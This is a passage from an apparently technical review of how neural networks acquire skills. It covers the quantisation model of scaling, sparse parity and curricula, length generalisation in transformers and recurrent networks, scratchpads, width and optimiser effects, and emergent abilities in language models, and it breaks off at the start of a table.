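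Language models are a harder test because nobody has a list of their skills. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill. On most tokens it improved at several sizes. That could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. Grouping examples gives better evidence of hidden steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which the loss on particular groups of examples showed sudden drops that were not visible in the average.

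### Frequency fixes the order better than the timing

The quantisation model assumes sharp steps and does not derive them from gradient descent. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that they occur in one setting. A two-layer network learns to imitate a target made of P neurons:

f(x) = Σ a_p σ(v_p · x)

The inputs are normally distributed and the directions v_p are perpendicular. The function σ is symmetric and has an information exponent above 2, which causes a long plateau for every target neuron. The strengths a_p fall as p^(−β), with β above ½.

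Let z be the squared overlap between a learning neuron and the direction it will eventually find. If σ is the fourth Hermite polynomial and z is still small, then

dz/dt ≈ 8a_p z², so z = 1/(1/z₀ − 8a_p t)

where z₀ is the overlap at the start. Like the relevant weights in a network that is learning parity, z barely moves for most of the time and then shoots up, here at about t = 1/(8a_p z₀). The network therefore learns the p-th neuron at a time proportional to p^β, and its loss then drops by an amount proportional to a_p², or p^(−2β). Adding up the drops still to come gives a loss proportional to p^(−(2β−1)). Since p grows as t^(1/β), the total loss is a power law in time:

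L(t) ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β)

With β = 0.8, doubling the training time cuts the loss by about 40%, until the network runs out of neurons.

Ren and colleagues did not have to assume that the skills are learned independently, because neurons with tiny weights hardly affect each other, and a target neuron no longer contributes to the loss once the network has matched it. But their proof requires the target neurons to have perpendicular directions and to be few compared with the number of inputs. It also requires very small starting weights and a new example at every step.

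The exponent depends on the learning rate as well as the data frequencies. If we treat each neuron's share of the loss as its frequency, then α = 2β − 1 = 0.6, and the quantisation model predicts an exponent of 0.375 for training steps. Ren and colleagues get 0.75 with a fixed learning rate, but 0.375 when they choose the learning rate to suit the number of examples, because learning weaker neurons then requires smaller steps. The power law is smooth in both cases.

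The choice of optimiser matters too. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two independent parities, one ten times as common as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rare parity, and made rapid progress on it only after it had finished learning the common one.

Methods that use only the sign of each gradient show why this can happen. Suppose the common task pushes a weight up with strength 1 and the rare task pushes it down with strength 0.1. The total is positive, so the weight moves up by a full step and the rare task has no influence. Once the network has learned the common task, only the push of 0.1 remains, but the weight still moves down by a full step. In a simplified model of training with a sign-based method, the delay did not depend on how often the rare task appeared. With plain SGD, the learning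 time was roughly proportional to 1/p, and Adam was in between. This may be why rare parities took less time than expected in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, who also used Adam.

These models all treat skills as independent, but real skills often depend on each other, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), which analyses the same set of parities, also assumes that the skills are built in from the start and that no two of them apply to the same input, as *Position* notes.

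Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such dependencies in nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 that combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models usually learned the combined tasks after their parts. They also reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order. The similarity disappeared when the researchers replaced the fixed accuracy with a given fraction of each model's own best score.

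Two of the models learned from very different data, one mainly from code and the other mainly from ordinary language. Dependencies between skills could explain a similar order of learning across models despite this difference, but so could frequency, if the parts of a task are more common in text than the combination. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the frequencies and train again.

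### Biased bits make parity easy

The distribution of inputs within a subtask can matter even more than how often the subtask occurs. If a string of +1s and −1s contains only one −1, a learner can tell from its parity label whether that bit is relevant. Such strings would be enough to find every relevant bit, but they almost never occur when all strings are equally likely.

Suppose each bit has an average of μ and the label is the product of k bits. The covariance of a bit with the label is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For a relevant bit, x_i² = 1 leaves a product of k − 1 bits, so

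covariance = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

For an irrelevant bit, both terms are μ^(k+1), so the covariance is zero. The table shows the result for k = 10. Its last column gives the number of examples needed for the typical random error for an irrelevant bit to fall to the covariance of a relevant bit.

| Average of each bit | Share of bits that are +1 | Covariance of a relevant bit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
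| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.0015 | about 350,000 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.074 | about 31 |
| 0.98 | 99% | 0.033 | about 12 |

Finding all the relevant bits reliably takes several times as many examples, but with strongly biased bits the number is still small.

Biased bits in effect turn a parity into a staircase, as *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) points out. If we write each bit as x_i = μ + z_i, where z_i has an average of zero, then

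x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + μ(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃

The single-variable terms lead to the pairs, and the pairs lead to the triple. With unbiased bits, μ = 0 and only the last term remains.

However, in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) found that networks trained only on biased strings fit their training data but made many errors on unbiased strings. If each of 100 bits has a 95% chance of being +1, a typical string contains about five −1s. An unbiased string typically contains about 50, which is about 20 standard deviations from the biased average, so the network never encounters such a string in training. It learns which bits matter but not how to combine them on unbiased strings.

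Cornacchia and Mossel proposed a curriculum, or planned order of examples, that starts with biased strings, which reveal the relevant bits, and then moves on to unbiased ones. They proved that a two-layer network trained this way can learn any parity of k bits, for even k, in time polynomial in the length of the string. The exponent of this polynomial does not grow with k, whereas the exponent in the statistical query (SQ) bound for unbiased strings does. The result does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed distribution of unbiased inputs. The proof assumes that the layers are trained separately and that labelled examples are available from whatever distribution the teacher chooses.

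In practice the dataset is usually fixed, and only the order can change. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied data in which a small share of the strings are sparse, with few −1s. If these strings are rare enough, a network trained on them first can learn a parity of six or more bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to the length of the string. Without that order, noisy gradient descent provably needs more steps on any fully connected network of similar size.

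The experiments used ordinary SGD to train a network with four hidden layers to compute the parity of five out of 100 bits. The sparse strings had one −1 on average. Training without the curriculum took more steps as sparse strings became rarer in the full data, whereas their rarity did not affect the number of steps with the curriculum. When half of all strings were sparse, the curriculum slowed learning, presumably because random batches already contained plenty of sparse strings.

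A good order for one target may be useless for another. The curriculum helped with

x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆

but hardly at all with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆). Abbe and colleagues suggest that it mostly helps with the smallest product in the target. In the second target, that product has only two bits, and the hard part is the leap of four bits that follows.

A curriculum can also teach the wrong thing first. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed target functions that depend on one set of bits when the input string has few +1s and on a different set when it has many. Training on strings with few +1s gives information about only the first set. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a target of this kind that noisy gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time.

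### Variety and the length of the context

Variety in the training data affects whether a network does better by storing answers in its weights or by working them out from the input. A stored word pair is enough to complete a common phrase, but not a name that never occurred in training. Data with many rare items that recur within a single text should therefore favour induction heads, while a few items repeated throughout the data should favour memorisation. Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that properties of the data distribution drive in-context learning in transformers, and Michaud and colleagues cite the Chan group's work on the effect of power-law frequencies.

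The number of different tasks may matter for the same reason. One would expect a threshold, like the critical dataset size in grokking, above which a general method needs smaller weights than storing every task separately. Training may still not find that method.

The structure of each example also affects what is learned. Baherwani and colleagues varied the number of input bits in their parity task for transformers and how many of those bits determined each output bit. The models could always learn patterns in which very few or nearly all bits were relevant. Patterns in between became harder to learn as the strings grew, and at 32 bits the models could not learn them. The counting argument behind the SQ bound suggests that these patterns are harder because there are many more possible sets of relevant bits. There are 4,960 ways to choose three bits out of 32, and the same number of ways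 to choose 29, but about 601 million ways to choose 16.

Baherwani and colleagues' other task used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at the same time. Each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers made the rows longer while keeping the total number of tokens in each batch the same. Learning changed from smooth to abrupt, and with 512 cells the models made no progress. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the models learned the task immediately, so the rule was not too difficult. It is less clear why longer rows hindered learning, because attention had to select from more cells, but each batch also contained fewer rows.

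### What repetition can and cannot add

In the quantisation model, learning a rare skill depends on how many different examples of it the dataset contains. If there are only 100, ten passes through the dataset give the network 1,000 chances to learn from them, but the number of different examples stays at 100. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this to language models, assuming that repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills. It concludes that the benefit of a larger model should depend on how much unique text is available, since model size and the amount of unique text both limit the number of skills the model can learn.

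Michaud and colleagues tested the effect of limited data by training repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples of their 500 parities. The number of parities the network eventually learned grew with the size of the set roughly as predicted. But the average test loss reached its lowest point before the network had learned all of them, so stopping there, as is common practice, meant missing the parities it would have learned later. They suspect that the cause was a lack of regularisation. Different skills in a mixture may need different stopping times, so the average loss can be a poor guide to when training should end.

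Repetition can still help a network learn more from the same examples, as it does in many single-index models. It is therefore reasonable to assume that repetition adds no skills beyond those the data contain, but this assumption does not describe how quickly training can find them.

### Tracing a circuit back to its examples

In the set of 500 parities, researchers know which examples teach which skill, because they built the data that way. For text, Michaud and colleagues tried to recover the groups from the gradients. If a network takes a small step of size η on example A, the loss on example B changes by about

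−η g_A · g_B

where g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two examples. Examples with similar gradients therefore help each other, and probably depend on the same weights.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" computed the gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients. The model has 19 million weights, not counting its token representations. Many clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, every token was a number that continued a numbered sequence, although the numbers differed. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

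The sizes of the clusters provide a rough check on the quantisation model. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, while the model predicted −1.08 from the way loss fell with network size. Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty to be at least 0.2, so the two slopes are compatible, but agreement within such a wide margin is weak evidence. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 for the 500 parities, where the true slope was −1.4.

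The clusters are only correlational evidence about the origin of circuits. The tokens came from a test set, so the model was not trained on them. The gradients came from a finished model, and the same examples may have interacted differently when the circuit was forming. The researchers also left out many tokens that the model could predict by copying from context, because the method had trouble grouping them. The clusters therefore reveal little about which text gave rise to induction heads.

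In patching experiments, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a Pythia model that had just acquired an ability into the version saved shortly before. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This shows that the attention patterns produced the ability, but it doesn't identify the training examples that led the model to form them.

To establish that, researchers have to change the data and train again. The curriculum experiments did this for whole groups of strings. According to Liu, Sun and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used a similar idea for language models in 2023, linking one skill to another if training on data for the first reduced the data needed for the second. This is causal evidence about groups of examples, but it concerns further training of existing models and does not identify a circuit.

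Testing individual examples in this way would take much more computation. One example among billions probably has little effect, and the timing varies even when the data stay the same. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten versions of each Pythia model, each started from different random weights, and found that the same ability appeared at very different times. If a circuit formed later after researchers removed some examples, a single run could not show whether the missing examples were the cause. The researchers would need many runs with and without those examples, and a third set with the same number of examples removed at random.

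## How much depends on the architecture and its size?

Gradient descent may rarely find an algorithm even when the architecture can represent it. Transformers can compute the parity of a long string, for example, but they rarely learn to, and what they learn on short strings fails on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, can learn parity from short strings and then handle strings a thousand times as long. Transformers do better on other tasks. Size matters too, partly because a larger network is more likely to contain neurons with favourable starting weights.

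### Why parity is fragile in a transformer

The task here is to compute the parity of all the bits in a string. There is no hidden subset to find, so the SQ bound gives no reason to expect failure. In principle, a transformer can average the bits by attending to them equally, and its neurons can then compute from that average whether the number of ones is odd or even. But changing one bit in a string of n moves the average by only 1/n and must flip the answer, so the output has to change more steeply with the average as the string gets longer.

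Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread, can amplify such small differences. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reports that Chiang and Cholak used it in 2022 to build by hand a transformer for parity, but found that training could not reach such a solution in practice.

Hahn and Rofin traced the difficulty to a property of the task. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits whose change would flip the answer, averaged over all strings. For strings of 101 bits, it is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. They also measured the sharpness of a solution, which is the average squared change in the output when all the weights shift slightly in a random direction. They proved that if a transformer is wide enough and answers +1 or −1,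 its sharpness on very long strings is at least about

average sensitivity / length of the string

however small the shift. For majority and copying, this ratio approaches zero as the strings get longer. For parity it is always 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. So even a tiny error in the weights ruins the solution once the strings are long enough.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the less sensitive functions. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness shot up just as the loss fell to zero.

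The theorem also implies that sensitive functions take up little of a transformer's weight space, so the preference for simple functions takes a specific form in this architecture. Hahn and Rofin tested this on random functions of 10 bits. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, then recorded their answers on all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and new transformers trained on the learned functions settled in flatter minima. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this work and links larger weights and a more sharply curved loss to functions that multiply more bits together.

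However, the theorem describes the loss around a solution and does not show that gradient descent fails to reach it. It also concerns the limit of very long strings and covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other. In most language models, positions can't attend to later ones.

### Shortcuts that break on longer strings

Parity is a simple case of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another with each symbol it reads. For parity there are two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. A recurrent network can imitate this directly. It keeps a list of numbers h, its hidden state, and updates it with the same function for every symbol:

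h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

A transformer with a few layers cannot update an automaton's state 100 times in sequence, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that it doesn't have to. Each symbol defines a rule that maps any state to the next. One layer can combine the rules for neighbouring symbols into rules for pairs, and the next can combine pairs into fours, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols. Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. Parity, for example, needs only one layer, which counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd.

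Training often finds such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, a deep enough network got more than 99% of the states right on new strings in the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, though, and in some runs accuracy rose and then fell.

These networks could probably learn parity on 100 bits because they were trained to output the state after every symbol, so each training string also provided the answers for all its prefixes. Hahn and Rofin's networks were given only the final answer.

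The counting shortcut can fail on counts that were absent from training if the neurons have simply memorised which counts are odd. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so training on such strings would rarely include other counts. As expected, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the share of ones, and it fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. Shifting the position labels at random during training helped with longer strings but did not solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause.

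An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no errors in either test. It also did better when the training data left out most of the states. But LSTMs are slower because they must process the symbols in order, while a transformer can process them all at once.

### How a recurrent network learns to handle any length

Even for a recurrent network, it isn't obvious why training on short strings should produce a method that works on long ones. If the training strings stop at 10 bits, the loss does not penalise failure on 11-bit strings. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, investigated this by training a recurrent layer of 100 ReLUs on the parity of every string of up to 10 bits. At first the loss fell only on the training strings. Then it fell suddenly on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

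To see what had changed, they treated each distinct hidden state as a state of an automaton and recorded where each new symbol led. Early in training, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to a lookup table. Once the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged, every symbol led to an existing state, so the automaton was finite and its behaviour was fixed for strings of any length.

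Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the fact that a small change in a hidden state causes only a small change in the output. For example, the strings 11 and 0000 both contain an even number of ones, so the right answers are the same for both whatever bits follow. If the network already answers correctly after 11, moving the hidden state for 0000 closer to the one for 11 can improve its answers after 0000. Gradient descent can therefore merge the two states without noise or a penalty on large weights.

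Their simplified model gives a condition for two nearby states to merge. The right answers must agree for every continuation in the training data, and

C < N · G^(n − m)

Here N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between hidden states. If the starting weights are small, G is below 1 and the distance shrinks on average. C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Long strings therefore merge more easily than short ones, and merging requires enough data and small enough starting weights.

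The experiments matched these predictions well. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future answer. As van Rossem and Saxe increased the amount of data or reduced the starting weights, accuracy on strings of 100 bits jumped from 50% to 100%. The final automaton still had many redundant states, because short strings and some others never merged, but it was equivalent to the two-state machine. Randomly generated automata gave similar results.

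The jump resembles grokking, and small starting weights favour generalisation in both. But the model considers only pairs of nearby states and treats them as freely adjustable, so it leaves out much of what happens in training. It also fits transformers less well. In one trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns split and then merged, but the hidden representations did not clearly merge. A transformer doesn't feed its state back through the same function, so merged representations would not create a loop that works at every length.

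### Which tasks transformers can extend

Transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which tasks. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also rules out operations that seem hard to learn, such as arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter, incorrect program fits them.

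| Task | Short RASP-L program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a list without repeats | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
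| Copy a list made of two symbols | no | fails |
| Add decimal numbers | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

A small difference between the two copying tasks changes what the network has to do. An induction head can copy a list without repeats, because each token has only one earlier occurrence. If the list contains only two symbols, the current token has many earlier occurrences, so the network has to keep track of its exact position in the list instead.

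Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make addition easier. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts at the last digits. If the network writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends only on the two digits in that place and a carry that it can work out from what it has just written. The researchers also put matching labels in front of the digits so that the network could find the right pairs. After training on sums of more than 40 digits, most networks added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. None did when the answer was written in the ordinary order with the same labels. But the ordinary order also worked when the training data included enough long carries, so the limits of an architecture also depend on the data.

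Such results make the conjecture useful, but failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that even when a short program exists, training may not find it easily, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues claim only that RASP-L predicts which tasks work, not that the trained weights contain the program.

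Later research replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a formally defined language based on counting. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program. However, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the guarantee applies to an idealised learner that selects a suitable solution as the training strings get longer, so it doesn't cover gradient descent.

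Experiments still support the prediction. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that in earlier tests with SGD, a version of C-RASP that includes positions distinguished the tasks on which models generalised from those on which they did not. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate at lengths up to 500 on tasks within C-RASP, while their accuracy on other tasks fell with length.

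A guarantee has little practical use unless we know how long the training strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP, even for programs with only two layers. A bound exists for transformers with fixed numerical precision, but it grows exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the strings in compressed form. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), some C-RASP tasks would need astronomically long training strings. The paper leaves bounds for gradient-based training to future work.

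### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer that generates text runs once for every token and can read what it has already written, which gives it the loop that its layers lack. A scratchpad is output in which the network writes intermediate results before its answer, like a language model's chain of thought.

For parity, the network can write the running result after each bit:

t_i = t_(i−1) XOR x_i

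Each step depends on only two bits, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found low sharpness even for strings of around 300 bits. Zhou and colleagues used a scratchpad that lists the position of each 1 and whether the count so far is odd or even. Most of their networks solved 50-bit strings perfectly after training on lengths above 35. Liu and colleagues also got perfect results on longer strings by combining a scratchpad with attention that favours recent tokens.

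Intermediate results also make sparse parity easier, because they help the network find the relevant bits. If 10 of 50 bits matter, there are about 10 billion possible sets of relevant bits. Suppose the training data also contain the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. Each of these nine results is the parity of two values that are already available, either two input bits or one input bit and the previous result. Even testing every pair of available values at each step would involve only about 13,000 candidates in total.

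The network learns what to write in a scratchpad from the training data, much as it learns which bits to combine next from the lower terms of a staircase function. If the data contain only the final answer, having space for a scratchpad does not help the network learn what to write there. The format matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that a scratchpad made it harder to find the most frequent symbol, because generating the scratchpad's contents required a more complicated program than the original task.

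Another way to provide a loop is to apply the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) does this, varying the number of repetitions with the problem. It reports better results than its baselines on longer inputs, on tasks including copying, parity and addition.

### Width, data and luck

A network's size affects learning in a different way from its type. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied sparse parity with a fixed set of training examples. They restated the SQ bound as a trade-off between four quantities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network can learn every parity of k out of n bits with a probability above δ only if

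weights × training steps × examples > ½ · δ · (number of possible parities)

A larger network or longer training can therefore make up for a shortage of data, as can accepting that fewer runs will succeed. The bound is only a minimum, and a network may need much more.

To show how width can replace data, Edelman and colleagues analysed a network in which each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights at 1 and the rest at 0. A neuron is lucky if those s weights cover all k relevant bits. Training then has to distinguish the relevant bits from only s − k others, which takes about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). The table shows the trade-off for 4 relevant bits out of 100, ignoring constant factors.

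| Weights that start at 1 | Lucky neurons | Examples needed, compared with starting all 100 weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 in 16 | 1/8 |
| 21 | 1 in 655 | 1/108 |
| 11 | 1 in 11,900 | 1/750 |

A network with 20,000 neurons would probably contain at least one lucky neuron even in the last case, but one with 100 probably would not. Extra width provides more starting points, and gradient descent develops the good ones. This differs from the random search that Barak and colleagues ruled out, because a lucky neuron must still learn which of its bits matter.

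Edelman and colleagues then did about 200,000 training runs, using networks with 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, extra width eventually stopped speeding up training, but those networks received new examples at every step, so data were not scarce. With fixed datasets that were barely large enough, networks took much longer to learn and often grokked. In narrow networks, adding examples sometimes made the results worse.

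Starting each neuron with only two nonzero weights worked best. Networks with ordinary starting weights showed a similar trade-off between width and data, though the proofs do not cover them. Wider networks also did better on most of 16 standard tabular classification tasks, and sparse starting weights helped on some. This is modest evidence that the mechanism matters outside parity.

In these results, the widest networks generalised from the fewest examples, even though they had the most capacity to memorise. This is evidence against the worry that spare weights mainly provide room for a lookup table.

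### Attention heads and other ways to mix positions

In a transformer, attention heads may play a similar role to lucky neurons. When Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on their 16 sparse parities, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. The researchers suggest that each head searches independently for a useful pattern, so adding heads makes it more likely that at least one finds it.

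To separate the number of heads from total size, they kept the network's width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads. With 128 heads that each handled a single number, the network still learned the parities quickly. That arrangement learned much more slowly on their cellular automata, where the network has to infer which of many rules generated the sequence. Such small heads probably cannot carry enough information about the rule. Deeper networks did worse on the parities than a single layer.

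Longer rows prolonged the plateau on the cellular automata, but changing the number of rules, possible cell values or rule applications per step did not affect it. This is further evidence that the delay came from finding the relevant cells.

MLP-Mixer, an architecture designed for images, replaces attention with a learned table of weights that mixes positions in the same way for every input. It learned the parity task about ten times as fast as the transformer. The task suits it because the relevant positions never change. On cellular automata it did worse than the transformer, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately at every position.

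Baherwani and colleagues also tested Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV, three modern architectures that carry a running state through the sequence. All three did worse than the transformer on both tasks, even though recurrence helps greatly in computing the parity of a whole string. A plausible reason is that a running parity takes one bit of memory, while the 16 sparse parities require the network to remember nearly all the input bits and retrieve a different three for each output. Each architecture was best when its built-in way of moving information matched what the algorithm required.

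### What the optimiser changes

The method of descent can also determine whether a network learns a task in a reasonable time. In the chain of ten weights that should multiply to 1, plain gradient descent takes about 125 million steps to bring the weights from 0.1 to 0.5, because each slope starts at only about 0.000000001. Sign descent moves every weight by a fixed amount, however small its slope, so with steps of 0.001 it needs only 400. Adam has a similar effect, which may be one reason why Barak and colleagues' transformers learned sparse parity with Adam but not with plain SGD.

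This speed depends on having the correct sign for the slope. If the gradient comes from a batch of examples and has a typical random error of 0.01, its sign in this example is right only about 50.000004% of the time, so the steps are almost random. Averaging over about 100 trillion times as many examples would reduce the error to the size of the slope. A different optimiser can therefore speed up training on a flat loss if the gradients are accurate, but it cannot recover information missing from them. For sparse parity, the SQ bound still applies.

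## Do large language models gain abilities in the same sudden way?

Small language models gain some abilities abruptly during training, much as small networks do on parity or modular addition. It is harder to show that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger, because a jump in score between two trained models can come from a strict scoring rule or from luck in their training runs.

### How strict scoring creates a jump

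Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. On some of their tests, accuracy stayed near zero over several model sizes and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method can cause such jumps. Many tests count an answer as right only if every token matches. The table shows the effect for answers of ten tokens, assuming errors are independent.

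| Accuracy per token | Share of answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If each answer on a test is ten tokens long and counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets half its tokens right would probably score zero on 100 questions, assuming its errors are independent. A moderate improvement in per-token accuracy, from 80% to 95%, would raise the expected score from 11% to 60%.

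This explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the datasets with sharp jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, still counted as emergent.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a real change. Suppose a model gets 39 digits of a 40-digit sum right and guesses the remaining digit, which depends on a long carry. If it then learns to carry, its accuracy per token only rises from 97.75% to 100%.

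### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved versions throughout training, and tested those versions on 12 sets of questions.

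On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. The other four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. At a loss of 2.2, the model gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 11%.

Models of different sizes followed almost the same curve, so a smaller model can cross the threshold if it trains on enough text. This also explains why an ability can seem to require a certain size. If the amount of text is fixed, the loss of a model with N weights is roughly

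L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L_∞, N₀ and α are constants. The loss therefore reaches a threshold η only when N is at least N₀(η − L_∞)^(−1/α).

To check whether scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues used two continuous measures on the exam questions. The first, the probability the model gave the right option, also began to rise at the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

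The Brier score improved even before the threshold, but that improvement did not require any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that always chooses the first with certainty scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

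This is good evidence that the thresholds on the exam questions did not result from all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers did not run the same check on the mathematics problems, where a single mistake can make the answer wrong. A threshold also does not mean that the ability appears all at once, since scores rose gradually after it. The value of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

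It is unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. But in experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU's exam questions are harder.

### When the same training gives different results

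Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size. Using four tasks, Zhao and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their random seed and found that the results were often bimodal, falling into two separate groups.

| Task | Models | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | transformers with 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 heads per layer | 200 |
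| Count through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | transformers with 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 |
| Turn English statements into questions | transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| Answer MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights | 80 for the smaller; the paper gives both 80 and 20 for the larger |

On the addition task, the networks wrote the digits in reverse order, with matching labels. No run at the smallest sizes could handle the longer sums. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, but failure was still common. Success became the most common result only in larger networks. Once networks were large enough for any run to succeed, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually with size.

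A simplified example shows how this can mislead researchers. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% succeed at a larger size, the average score rises from 41% to 59%, although no model scores near either figure. If researchers train one model of each size, there are four possible results, because each model can either succeed or fail.

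| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
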